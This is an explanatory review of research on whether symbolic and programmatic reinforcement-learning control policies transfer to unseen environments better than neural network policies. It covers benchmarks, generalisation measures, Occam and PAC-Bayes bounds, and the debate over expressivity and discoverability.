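# Do interpretable control policies transfer to unseen environments better than deep neural policies?

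## Policies, programs and what counts as an unseen environment

A control policy is a rule that maps what a machine observes to what it does next. Thermostats, autopilots and walking robots all use one. Engineers traditionally wrote these rules by hand as short formulas, and industry came to depend on them. A 2002 survey of more than 11,000 controllers in refining, chemicals and paper, cited in *Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning* (Hein, Limmer and Runkler, 2020), found the same three-term formula in 97% of the regulatory ones. Reinforcement learning instead finds the rule from data on which actions led to good results. Deep reinforcement learning stores the rule in a neural network, which can involve thousands of composed non-linear operations, according to *Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning* (2021). Learning can also produce a short program, a decision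 tree or an equation. Since 2018, several research groups have reported that these symbolic policies keep working in environments where they were never trained, while neural ones fail. Whether that is so, and why, depends a good deal on what "symbolic", "environment" and "working" mean.

Reinforcement learning divides a task into time steps. At step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$, the policy $\pi$ picks an action $a_t$, and the environment moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ and pays out a number, the reward $r_{t+1}$. Often the policy sees only part of the state, its observation. The return adds up the rewards from a starting point onwards and gives later ones less weight:

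$$\mathcal{R} = \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k+1}, \qquad 0 \le \gamma \le 1.$$

Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2017), in *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*, set $\gamma = 0.97$ and $T = 100$ for a balancing task, so the last reward counts for about 5% as much as the first. Learning means searching a class of policies $\Pi$ for the one with the highest expected return. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, point out that $\Pi$ can be every setting of the weights in one network architecture, or every program that a domain-specific language allows. Such a language is a small programming language whose grammar fixes what a policy can compute and observe. A class may be expressive enough to contain a policy that works everywhere, but the training procedure may never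 find it, which is a problem of discoverability.

### One task, five forms

The cart-pole task is the standard toy problem. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart, and the policy pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling. Four numbers describe the state completely: the pole's angle $\theta$ and angular velocity $\omega$, and the cart's position $x$ and velocity $v$. In the version Hein and colleagues used in 2020, the policy applies a force between −10 and +10 newtons every 0.025 seconds. The reward is 0 while the pole is nearly upright and the cart nearly central, −1 once the pole tips past 0.7 radians or the cart leaves its track, and −0.1 in between.

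A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, the three-term formula of the survey, reacts to an error $e$, the distance between a measured value and its target. It adds a term for the present error, a term for the accumulated past error and a term for how fast the error is changing:

$$\mathrm{PID}(e) = k_P\, e + k_I \int e\, dt + k_D \frac{de}{dt}.$$

For the cart-pole, Hein and colleagues ran two of these side by side, one on the angle and one on the position, and mixed their outputs in the proportion 95 to 5. They also let genetic programming, a search that breeds formulas and keeps the best, look for an equation. One result was

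$$a = 6.98\,\theta + 2\,\omega + x + 0.94\,v,$$

which is close to a PID controller without the integral term, since $\omega$ and $v$ are the rates of change of $\theta$ and $x$.

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the state and ends in an action. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, obtained theirs by distillation: they trained a neural policy and then fitted a tree to imitate its actions. For a cart-pole variant in which the cart also has to travel to the right, a tree with three nodes earned the maximum reward. A tree of that size has room for one question, where $z$ is one of the four state variables and $c$ a learned threshold:

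```
if z > c:  push one way
else:      push the other way
```

A state machine adds memory. It has a handful of modes, each with its own action, and conditions for moving between them. A hand-written sketch for the cart-pole, with $h$ a small constant, could look like this:

```
mode RIGHT: push right; if θ + ω < -h, go to mode LEFT
mode LEFT:  push left;  if θ + ω >  h, go to mode RIGHT
```

When $\theta + \omega$ lies between $-h$ and $h$, the same state can lead to either push, depending on the current mode. A tree or equation that takes only the present state as input cannot reproduce this behavior.

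A program with a loop, again as a sketch, might read:

```
while the pole is up:
    if θ + ω > 0: push right
    else:         push left
```

The loop adds little here, because the simulator already calls the policy at every step. Loops matter when a program starts once and runs until the episode ends. Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid, has `while` and `repeat` loops, along with tests such as whether the cell ahead is clear.

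The neural version has the same four inputs and the same single output. Hein and colleagues used a network with two hidden layers of ten units in their 2017 experiments:

$$a = W_3 \tanh\big(W_2 \tanh(W_1 s + b_1) + b_2\big) + b_3.$$

The matrices $W$ and offsets $b$ contain 171 learned numbers in total, which is few by current standards but too many to take in at a glance.

Policies of different forms can perform about equally well on the task itself. In the 2020 comparison by Hein and colleagues, the PID controller had a penalty of 3.04 on the simulator's true dynamics (lower is better), the equation above had 2.73, and neural policies with weights tuned by a swarm search averaged 2.83. Neural fitted Q iteration, which trains a network differently, had a penalty of 5.4 using the same 10,000 recorded transitions. The gap between the two neural results was far larger than the gap between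 the better one and the one-line equation. This is only one easy task, but it is a reason to check how a policy was produced before attributing its score to its form.

### Symbolic, compact, readable, limited to few inputs

*Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019) includes a learned program for the accelerator of a simulated racing car. If the car is within 0.011 of the centre line, a PID controller steers the engine speed towards 0.45 on the sensor's scale; otherwise an identical controller steers it towards 0.39. The program is symbolic, because it can be written in a small formal language. It is compact, and a person can read it and predict roughly what the car will do. It also uses only two of the 29 available sensors. If such a program still works on a new track where a network with all 29 inputs crashes, any of these properties might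 be the reason, and a policy can have one without the others.

Symbolic policies can be enormous. For half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree with 9,757 nodes, which scored 4,014 against 4,189 for the network it imitated. A reader could trace any single decision down a branch but could not predict the gait from reading the tree. Size depends on the extraction method as well as the task. On the video game Pong, their method needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while an older distillation method needed 7,967.

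The cart-pole equation is compact and readable, yet it uses every available input. It is also, strictly speaking, a neural network with four weights and no hidden layer, so for policies this small the difference between "neural" and "symbolic" is a matter of labelling.

A policy can also have few inputs and still be large. In the mountain-car task, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, and the state is just its position and velocity. Hein and colleagues measured the size of each policy by counting the parts of its formula, with one point for a variable, constant, addition or multiplication, two for a division, four for a hyperbolic tangent and five for an "if". Their mountain-car network takes only these two inputs but scores 1,581 points. The policy "push in the direction you are already moving" scores one point and also gets the car up the hill, though in more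 steps.

Compact formulas can be hard to read, too. For a physical cart-pole with cheap, noisy sensors, Hein and colleagues offered the search 50 inputs (ten time steps of angle, position, their velocities and the action), and it returned

$$a = 25\,\theta_t - \frac{\theta_{t-9}}{0.65 + \omega_{t-8}} + x_{t-7} + v_{t-1}.$$

They call this equation human-interpretable. It is short and uses five of the 50 inputs, but the fraction grows without limit as the angular velocity of eight steps ago approaches −0.65, and a reader would need some thought to work out what the cart would do then. They acknowledge that their working definition of interpretability is a proxy, in which they declare a class of models interpretable and then search within it. The proxy measures form and size but does not test whether a reader can predict the policy's behaviour.

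### When is an environment new?

Testing transfer requires a family of environments. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes such a family as a contextual Markov decision process. A parameter $c$, the context, stays constant within an episode but can change between episodes. It can affect everything except the set of actions, including the starting states, the physics, the observations and the reward. The context might be the race track, the size of a grid, the gap between two parked cars or the friction of a floor. An experiment consists of a set of training contexts and a set of test contexts, and what its results show about transfer depends on how the two sets relate.

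The mildest test uses new environments drawn from the same range as the training ones. Procgen, a suite of arcade games, generates each level from a random number. The usual protocol trains a policy on 200 levels and tests it on the full distribution of levels, and a policy that fails this test has memorised its training levels.

A policy must generalize further when test values fall outside the training range. Rajabpour and colleagues describe a parking task in which the gap between the cars is between 12.0 and 13.5 in training and between 11.0 and 12.0 in the test, and grid tasks that grow from 8×8 or 12×12 cells in training to 100×100 in the test. Testing within the training range is usually called interpolation, and testing outside it extrapolation. An experiment with several parameters can mix the two, as *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement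 Learning* (2024) notes, since friction may stay within its training range while gravity falls outside it. Kirk and colleagues add a case in between, in which familiar values appear in a new combination. If every slippery floor in training was small, a large slippery floor is a new combination even though neither value is new.

An environment can also be unseen because its rules have changed, as when a game has a new mode or an object that used to help now harms. These changes don't lie further along a scale on which the training environments varied. Kirk and colleagues distinguish ordered parameters from unordered ones, and only ordered parameters have a range that a value can fall outside. When the rules change, the training data may contain no hint of the right behaviour, and if the reward itself changes, a policy usually needs some signal of the new goal before we can expect it to succeed.

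Race tracks are hard to classify under this scheme because they vary in turns, length and width, so no single number places a track inside or outside the training range. A policy trained on one track has seen only one value of the context, so every other track is new to it. A gentler track and one with sharper bends are therefore both "out-of-distribution", meaning that the training distribution would never or almost never have produced them, even though they test quite different things.

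Transfer here means zero-shot transfer, in which the policy runs in the new environment exactly as training left it. Under Kirk and colleagues' definition, the learner gets no further training in the test environments and no data from them, but memory within an episode is allowed. In *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025), for instance, the agent has to infer hidden gravity or friction from the results of its own actions. Adaptation by further training instead measures how fast a policy can relearn. Kirk and colleagues give a practical reason to care about zero-shot transfer, which is that checking a policy takes a lot of resources and each update would require another check. This reason applies with some force to interpretable policies.

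### Four ways to keep score

The plainest measure is the test return, the average return over the test environments. Where an episode simply succeeds or fails, this is the success rate. The generalisation gap compares it with training:

$$\mathrm{gap}(\pi) = R(\pi, \text{training}) - R(\pi, \text{test}).$$

A policy can have a small gap without transferring well. One that acts at random performs equally badly in the training and test environments, so its gap is likely to be zero. When the test environments are harder for every policy, as narrower parking spaces are, the gap also reflects the added difficulty as well as poor transfer. Kirk and colleagues recommend test performance as the main measure. They would use the gap to break ties, or where assurance about deployment matters more than the expected score.

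Both numbers are usually averaged over seeds, which are independent training runs started from different random numbers. An average doesn't show how the successes are spread across seeds, so some papers report the share of seeds whose policy solves every test case. Others measure success only among seeds that learned the training task. For their racing networks, Rajabpour and colleagues count a seed only if its car can complete a lap of the training track.

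These measures can contradict each other. Suppose two learning methods are each run with ten seeds, with 100 starting positions in training and 100 in the test. Three of method A's seeds solve every start in both settings, and the other seven solve none. All ten of method B's seeds solve every training start and 70 of the 100 test starts.

| Measure (invented numbers) | Method A | Method B | Ranks higher |
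|---|---|---|---|
| Average test success | 30% | 70% | B |
| Generalisation gap | 0 points | 30 points | A |
| Seeds that solve every test start | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 | A |
| The same, among seeds that learned the training task | 3 of 3 | 0 of 10 | A |

Two papers could report these results as opposite findings even if neither contained a mistake, and the parking experiments described later are a real example.

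Which row matters depends on what a user can do about failure. Method A's bad seeds fail visibly during training, so an engineer who can do ten runs can discard the seven that fail and keep a policy that solved every test start. Method B's seeds all look perfect until the environment changes, so the engineer can't identify the bad ones beforehand. If only one run is possible, though, B is the better choice on average. The last row also needs care because its denominator can be tiny. Three successes out of three are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate as low as about 29%. Counting only seeds that succeeded in training may also compare unlike groups, because it can include nearly all of one method's seeds but only the few from the other that got through a difficult training task.

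## The view that program structure itself improves transfer

Several groups that build programmatic policies hold that a policy's form itself helps it transfer. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, wrote that a policy language can encode the learner's "inductive bias", meaning its preferences among policies that fit its data equally well. A year later, Verma and colleagues listed "better generalization to unseen environments" among the advantages of short programs. Inala, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize*, described state machines as "strongly biased towards policies that inductively generalize", a bias they found lacking in deep reinforcement learning. Inductive generalisation here means solving instances that need more repetitions of a behaviour than any training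 instance did. Silver, Allen and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Bayesian Imitation Learning with Logical Program Policies*, attributed neural networks' failure to learn grid games from a few examples to "an underconstrained policy class and a weak prior".

These statements rest on three different arguments, about which policies a language can't express, how short its programs are, and whether one policy in the class solves every environment. The arguments depend on different assumptions, so evidence against one may not count against the others.

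### A restricted language as a regulariser

A regulariser is anything that keeps a learner from fitting the accidents of its training data, usually by penalising or forbidding complicated solutions. Applied to policies, the argument runs:

1. A flexible class contains many policies that score well in the training environments, and most of them rely on details that other environments lack.
2. A restricted language excludes most of those policies before training starts.
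3. The policies that remain behave in much the same way from one environment to the next.
4. So a policy in the language that scores well in training is more likely to score well elsewhere.

Verma and colleagues, for example, restrict their racing programs with a grammar they call a sketch. It allows only PID controllers and if-statements that switch between them, and the search fills in the sensors, thresholds and coefficients. They credit these constraints with making the programs steer more smoothly and tolerate noise better than the neural policy, and they conclude that a well-designed sketch "can serve as a regularizer".

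Step 2 holds by construction, so the argument depends mostly on step 3, which depends on who designed the sketch. The researchers conclude that their policies transfer easily "assuming a well-designed sketch". Their experiments also can't separate the effect of the sketch from that of the language. When they removed the sketch and searched the full language for twelve hours, they found no program that could finish a lap, so they had no unsketched program to test for transfer. In their 2019 work, the search started from a hand-written PID controller, and runs that started from a neural policy failed on several tracks.

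Verma (2019), in *Verifiable and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning through Program Synthesis*, presents this dependence on human knowledge as a strength, because a language gives the designer a systematic way to put that knowledge in. His further claim that deep reinforcement learning lacks methods for specifying an inductive bias goes too far. Designers specify one when they penalize large weights, withhold certain inputs, or use a convolutional layer, which applies one small filter at every position of an image. A language may well be a better tool than these for a given task, but showing that requires comparing them.

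### Short programs and the Occam bound

The second argument is based on Occam's razor. A simple explanation that fits the observations is less likely to fit them by accident, because there are fewer simple explanations to try. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) states the classical result that the number of examples a learner needs depends on the description length of the learned model. If programmatic policies are short and neural policies are long, a program's training score should be more trustworthy than a neural policy's.

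The result for policies takes three steps. The setting follows *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018), which treats each whole environment as one data point. Suppose the $n$ training environments are drawn independently from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let $\hat R(\pi)$ be the policy's average return over those $n$ environments, and $R(\pi)$ its expected return in a fresh environment from $\mathcal{D}$.

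Start with a single policy, chosen before anyone looks at the training environments. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an average of $n$ independent values strays far from its expectation:

$$\Pr\big(|\hat R(\pi) - R(\pi)| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

A learner chooses its policy after seeing the training environments, however, so the guarantee has to hold for every policy it could have chosen. With $L$ bits one can name at most $2^L$ policies. The chance that at least one of them strays by $\varepsilon$ is no larger than the sum of their separate chances:

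$$\Pr\big(\text{some policy strays by } \varepsilon\big) \le 2^L \cdot 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Finally, set the right-hand side equal to a tolerated failure probability $\delta$ and solve for $\varepsilon$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy in the class satisfies

$$|\hat R(\pi) - R(\pi)| \le \sqrt{\frac{L \ln 2 + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reviews Kraft's inequality, which allows the policies to have different lengths. If no codeword in a code is the beginning of another, the sum of $2^{-\ell}$ over all codewords, where $\ell$ is a codeword's length, is at most 1. We can therefore give each policy $\pi$ a share $\delta\, 2^{-\ell(\pi)}$ of the tolerated failure probability, and the same formula holds with the policy's own length in place of $L$. The code then acts as a prior distribution in which every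 extra bit halves a policy's prior probability.

For a program of 100 bits, 1,000 training environments and $\delta = 0.05$, the numerator is $69.3 + 3.7 = 73.0$. Dividing by 2,000 and taking the square root gives 0.19, so a program that averages 0.90 in training will, with at least 95% probability, average at least 0.71 in fresh environments. For a network with 10,000 weights of 32 bits each, $L$ is 320,000 and the bound is about 10.5, which is uninformative because two returns between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1. Reducing the network's bound to 0.19 would require about three million training environments.

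| Policy | Bits | Error at most ($n$ = 1,000, $\delta$ = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Program of 100 bits | 100 | 0.19 |
| Six constants of 32 bits, without the program around them | 192 | 0.26 |
| Cart-pole network with 171 weights, 8 bits each | 1,368 | 0.69 |
| The same network, 32 bits each | 5,472 | 1.38 (no information) |
| Network with 10,000 weights, 32 bits each | 320,000 | 10.5 (no information) |

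The six constants in the second row come from the accelerator program that Verma and colleagues published in 2018. If each constant is given as many bits as a network weight, even this three-line program takes more than 100 bits. The middle rows show how much the bound depends on the way bits are counted. Rounding the small network's weights to 8 bits changes its bound from useless to weak but meaningful, provided that the rounded network still performs the task.

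### What the bound does not cover

The derivation compares training environments with fresh ones from the same distribution. It is silent about narrower parking gaps or larger grids than training could have produced, and those are the cases on which claims about programs and transfer mostly rest. An invented example shows why length alone can't close the gap. Suppose a robot has to walk to the end of a corridor, and every training corridor is three cells long. Two programs solve all of them:

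```
repeat 3:                      move
while the cell ahead is clear: move
```

The two programs are about equally short, and both have a perfect training score, but only the second works in a corridor of ten cells. A learner with an Occam prior has little reason to choose the second, whereas adding one training corridor of a different length would distinguish them.

The bound is uninformative for many of the published comparisons because they train on one environment. Verma and colleagues synthesised each racing program on a single track. With $n = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives 1.36 for a policy of zero bits, so no program is short enough to make the bound informative. Counting time steps instead of environments doesn't help. A lap contains thousands of steps, but they depend on one another and all come from the same track. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable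 Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2025) accounts for the dependence by including the mixing time in its bound, roughly how long the process takes to become nearly independent of its starting state. The bound gives informative certificates for Soft Actor-Critic, a standard deep reinforcement learning method, but accounting for dependence doesn't make steps from one track evidence about other tracks.

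The choice of language matters too, because it determines which policies count as short. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) restates the standard result that Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates an object, is the best computer-independent measure of description length up to an additive constant. But for a 100-bit policy, that constant may be larger than the policy. A designer who makes "PID controller" a primitive of the language can write one in a few bits, but plain arithmetic would take many more. The bound still holds if the designer fixes the language before seeing any training environments. If the designer instead revises the sketch after watching candidate programs crash, the training data have influenced the code, and $2^L$ no longer counts every program that could have resulted.

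### Networks can have short descriptions too

The comparison in the table counts all 32 bits of every weight. This is the weakest premise in the Occam's razor argument against networks, because many weights can change a good deal without affecting what a network does and so don't need to be specified precisely.

PAC-Bayes theory uses this slack. It evaluates a probability distribution $Q$ over policies and replaces $L \ln 2$ with the Kullback-Leibler divergence between $Q$ and a prior $P$ fixed in advance. This divergence measures how far training had to move from the prior. If $Q$ puts all its probability on one policy whose prior probability is $2^{-L}$, the divergence is exactly $L \ln 2$, so the Occam term is a special case. If $Q$ is spread over many settings of the weights that all work, the divergence can be far smaller than the raw bit count.

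Majumdar and colleagues applied this to robots. A neural network that controls a grasping arm, trained on 2,000 objects, had a guaranteed success rate of 70.6% on new objects from the same distribution. For obstacle avoidance with a depth sensor, training in 1,000 environments gave a guarantee that 87.9% of runs would avoid a collision. An obstacle-avoiding drone with a guarantee of 88.6% succeeded in 18 of 20 real flights. They describe only the grasping policy as neural, but it shows that a neural controller can have an informative guarantee of the kind that the raw count rules out. They also extend the method to cases where the test environments come from a different distribution.

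A parallel line of work compresses the network. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) traces this work back to 2018 and 2019, when Arora, Zhou and their colleagues replaced the number of weights in the generalisation bound with the code length of a compressed network. Lotfi and colleagues tightened the bounds in 2022 by training only within a small subspace of the weights and then rounding them. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) reports that recent bounds of this type get tighter as models get larger, and that large networks tend towards solutions of low Kolmogorov complexity. On that account, networks already have their own Occam prior. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) offers a possible mechanism. It proves that, as tasks become ever more complex, minimising training loss plus a suitably weighted penalty on the size of the weights compresses the data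 about as well as the best possible program would.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to control policies. The weight-norm theorem holds in a limit and assumes that training finds the global optimum. Yang and colleagues measured how many extra bits a network needs to encode its training labels while it is still learning them, compared with the finished network. On two sets of small images, this number had correlations above 0.9 with the generalisation error. But they still describe it as debated whether Occam reasoning holds for networks with more weights than data. In the worked example, the network with 10,000 weights would have to be compressed to fewer than 2,880 bits, or 0.29 bits per weight, before the bound fell below 1. The compression results make that conceivable, but a policy trained by reinforcement learning has no such guarantee until someone compresses it. A program's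 length is known as soon as it is written, which is a practical advantage, but it supports a weaker claim than that programs are simple and networks are not.

### A class that contains the right policy and little else

The argument from Inala and colleagues is the one that could reach beyond the training distribution. They claim that their class of state machines is both "realizable" and "identifiable". A class is realizable if it is expressive enough to contain a policy that works everywhere, and identifiable if a learner can find that policy from limited data. One strict way to write the two conditions, for a class $\Pi$, is:

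$$\text{realizable:}\quad \text{some } \pi \in \Pi \text{ solves every environment;}$$

$$\text{identifiable:}\quad \text{every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ that solves the training set solves every environment.}$$

If both hold, success in training implies success everywhere, however far the test environments are from the training ones. Transfer depends on whether the class has any members that succeed in training but fail elsewhere, not on the number of bits.

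The main example is a car that has to leave a parking space between two other cars. The learned state machine drives forward and to the left until it is within 0.31 of the car in front, then backward and to the right until it is within 0.33 of the car behind. It repeats this until the car is far enough to the side that the way out is clear, and then straightens up. The same loop works for a narrower gap, with more repetitions. This makes the class of state machines realizable for the task (it contains a policy that solves it), at least over some range of gaps.

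The case for identifiability rests on the small number of modes, at most four in all of their benchmarks. A rival policy that memorises a fixed plan (forward, back, forward, back, forward, out) instead of looping might solve every training gap and fail in a tighter one. Written as a state machine, that plan needs a separate mode for each stage, so a limit of four modes excludes it but still allows the loop. The corridor example goes wrong because its language contains both programs, whereas in the parking task the mode limit removes the misleading one.

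The exclusion is not complete, because a state machine can also express a loop whose thresholds suit only wide gaps, and that loop would pass the training set too. Inala and colleagues support identifiability with experiments, not a theorem, and limit the claim to tasks where a simple behaviour repeats. They note that the number of possible transition structures grows exponentially with the number of modes, and that the data needed to pick out the right one may as well. Even an identifiable policy can be hard to find, which is a question of discoverability. When they optimised state machines directly by numerical methods, the results were poor even in training, so their method uses a more flexible teacher to guide the search.

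Realizability depends on both the task and the policy class. A four-mode state machine suits parking but not a task with twelve distinct stages. The argument therefore supports only the claim that programs transfer when the designer has picked a language in which the general solution is easy to write and overfitted ones are hard. A designer could in principle do the same with a network by giving it memory or restricting its inputs.

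### Logical program policies on six grid games

Silver and colleagues tested these ideas most directly, because they varied the language, the prior and the learner separately. They trained both their own policies and the neural networks used for comparison to imitate an expert's demonstrations, without using reward. The six games are played on grids of varying size, and each action is a click on one cell. In Nim, two players remove matchsticks from two columns, and the learner has to beat a perfect opponent.

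A logical program policy decides for each cell whether a click there is allowed. The decision is a logical formula built from small yes-or-no tests, and the tests are programs in a hand-made language with just five methods. A test looks at the clicked cell, or at a cell with a given content, and checks what is there, or a fixed offset away, or first in line along some direction. The winning tactic in Nim is to level the two columns, which takes only a few such tests:

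```
click a cell if  it holds a matchstick
            and  the cell beside it is empty
            and  the cell diagonally below it holds a matchstick
```

Every position in the rule is relative to the click, so the rule works for columns of any height.

The prior comes from a grammar that assigns a probability to each test. In a game with four possible cell values, a test that checks the cell immediately to the right for a given value takes about 8 bits to encode. Checking two cells to the right takes nearly 7 bits more, because the grammar makes an offset of two a hundred times less likely than an offset of one. The learner lists tests from most to least probable. It treats each of the expert's clicks as a positive example and all the other cells as negative ones, and fits a decision tree to the test results. It scores each resulting policy by its prior probability and how well it fits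 the examples, then combines the best 25.

Each game had 11 training instances and 9 test instances. With five demonstrations or fewer, the method could solve all nine test instances in every game. This result is for the best of ten sets of demonstrations, as if a good teacher had chosen them, and the average set did less well. A standard convolutional network won all of its training instances but failed on the test instances. A fully convolutional network, which applies the same local filters at every cell, did better in four of the games but still much worse than the method.

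More data closed the gap in the two games where Silver and colleagues tried it. The fully convolutional network reached a perfect test score with 100 demonstrations in Nim and 500 in a chess endgame, and the standard network needed 1,000 and 5,000. The program's advantage in these two games was therefore that it needed between 20 and 1,000 times fewer demonstrations. For each game, the researchers drew training and test boards from the same fixed range of sizes, so the result concerns learning from few samples more than extrapolation, although five training boards will seldom span the whole range.

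Silver and colleagues removed components one at a time to find out which ones mattered. The table shows the share of the nine test instances that each version solved.

| Version | Nim | Chess endgame | Chase | Stop the Fall | Reach for the Star | Fence In | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Prior counts tests, ignores their complexity | 1.0 | 0.78 | 1.0 | 0.78 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.93 |
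| No preference for simple policies in the prior | 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.87 |
| Neural network on 10,000 tests | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| The same, with a sparsity penalty | 1.0 | 0.11 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.19 |

Removing the prior's preference for simpler programs lowered performance by 13 points on average, with most of the drop in one game. This may understate the value of simplicity, because the greedy tree learner was still in place and it also favours a few informative tests. Too much simplicity was also harmful. In a separate experiment with noisy demonstrations of Nim, a learner that assumed too much noise settled on oversimplified policies and treated expert moves that didn't fit them as mistakes.

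The Occam bound doesn't explain these results. Even the simplest test takes at least 4 bits to encode under the grammar, and the smallest learned policy, for the game Fence In, has nine tests, so it takes at least 36 bits. With 11 training instances, the bound is at least 1.14. For Chase, with 97 tests, the bound is much higher. The policies still worked, which is consistent with the bound because it only limits how badly they can do. Their success suggests that the language was a good match for the games, as in the argument from identifiability, and that brevity alone would not have been enough.

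It is harder to tell from the table how much of the success comes from the hand-made language. The language wasn't enough by itself, since a search over whole policies in the same language, with no tree learner to combine the tests, solved about 45% of Nim and nothing else. The neural network also failed when given the 10,000 tests, but it had to find the few relevant ones with very little data. No version gave a network only the 9 to 97 tests that the learned policies used, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of logical form from the benefit of having the right few inputs.

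The language does build in the assumptions that positions relative to the click matter and that a single test may scan along a line of any length. The fully convolutional network shares the first assumption, but its eight layers of 3×3 filters cover only eight cells in each direction. The designers used one language for all six games, which is evidence against the suspicion that they wrote the answers into it. For the video game Breakout, they had to replace the test for clicked cells with tests for the four joystick actions, and they restricted the search to four of the 15 pixel values, those of the paddle and the ball. After one demonstration of 500 frames, the policy matched the expert's score over the same length of play in all ten test games. Silver and colleagues call the restriction to paddle and ball "a problem-specific hack that injects additional prior knowledge", though they expect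 that a search over some five million programs would have worked without it.

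## The view that training, not representation, decides transfer

Silver and colleagues trained programs and networks on the same demonstrations, but in the reinforcement learning comparisons behind the stronger claims about transfer, the two often differed in what they could observe and how they learned. Rajabpour and colleagues argued in 2025 that such differences explain much of the programs' reported advantage. They re-ran three benchmarks, in which a policy drives a racing car, moves Karel the robot around a grid, or steers out of a parking space. When the reward favoured slower driving, most of the networks that learned their training track also completed unseen tracks. Small networks that could see only the adjoining cells solved much larger grids. Parking remained hard for both kinds of policy.

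They revised the paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 under the title *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL* (OOD means "out-of-distribution"). The revised paper argues that a representation, the form in which a policy is written, allows transfer under two conditions. The class of policies has to include one that works in the unseen environments (expressivity), and the search has to be able to find it (discoverability). The paper argues that programs and networks were both expressive enough for all three benchmarks, but the usual way of training networks missed the policies that transfer.

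The preprint recommended programs for problems that need constructs networks have difficulty learning, such as stacks and queues, while the revision recommends asking whether a given representation can express the solution and whether training can find it. The revision also makes a stronger claim than the preprint, that neural policies "can match or exceed" programmatic ones on the benchmarks. For parking, the preprint's data support this claim only by average test success. More programs than networks succeeded from every test start, and the preprint concluded that programs had generalised slightly better.

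### Four combinations of class and search

Let $A(E_{\text{train}}, \omega)$ be the policy that a training procedure $A$ returns for the training environments $E_{\text{train}}$ and the seed $\omega$. One way to write the two conditions is:

$$\text{expressivity:}\quad \text{some } \pi \in \Pi \text{ solves } E_{\text{test}};$$

$$\text{discoverability:}\quad \Pr_\omega\big[A(E_{\text{train}}, \omega) \text{ solves } E_{\text{test}}\big] \text{ is high.}$$

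| Does the class contain a policy that transfers? | Does training find it? | Example | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A small network that sees the cells around Karel and its own last action | Nothing needed |
| Yes | No | A racing network rewarded for speed on an easy track | A different reward, fewer inputs, more varied tracks |
| No | No | The Karel network without its last action | Memory or other inputs |
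| No | Apparently | A program without loops that passes every test corridor | Longer test corridors, which expose it |

The racing network's architecture allows it to slow down for a sharp bend. But if braking never helps on the training track, training does not favor a policy that brakes. Programs can fail in the same way. Without a sketch, Verma and colleagues' search never found the successful racing programs, although the full language contained them.

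The third row comes from a task in which Karel climbs stairs. Karel senses only the cells around it, so one position on the way up looks exactly the same as another on the way down. A network without memory must respond to both the same way, however long it trains. If the input also includes the last action, the network can tell them apart. So changing the inputs can affect expressivity as well as discoverability.

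The fourth row is strictly impossible, because no search can find a policy that the class lacks. But expressivity is always relative to a set of test environments. Suppose a language has no loops and allows at most 20 copies of the instruction "if the cell ahead is clear, move". A program with all 20 copies solves every corridor that needs up to 20 moves. An experimenter will conclude that it generalises after testing it on corridors of ten cells, but that it doesn't after testing it on corridors of 30. A class can therefore be expressive enough for a benchmark without containing a policy that works at every size.

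### Do programs and small networks span the same policies?

The revised paper attributes the similar results of programs and networks to their policy classes. The languages in the earlier studies, it argues, span policies similar to those of neural networks. This may seem odd, because programs have loops and a simple network doesn't. But the simulator calls the policy at every time step, which already supplies a loop. Rajabpour and colleagues point out that a decision tree could express the repetitive parking manoeuvre if its input included the last action. A sketch of such a tree might be:

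```
if the last action was forward:
    if the car in front is close: go backward
    else:                         go forward
else:
    if the car behind is close:   go forward
    else:                         go backward
```

The last action replaces the state machine's mode, though a full solution would also need a test for when the way out is clear. A small network can approximate such a tree closely, because the tree only compares a few numbers with thresholds. The racing programs are even easier to represent, because a single linear unit can compute a PID controller's output when given its three error terms as inputs.

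Qiu and Zhu (2022), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning without Oracles*, called the two policy spaces "very different" and gave this as the reason that programs trained to imitate a neural policy perform significantly worse than it does. The two positions can be reconciled, because a modest network can reproduce a short program even though a short program can't reproduce every network. To show that networks could have transferred, Rajabpour and colleagues only need the network class to include something close to the successful program. A gap in imitation is also weak evidence about the classes, because the search may have missed a better program.

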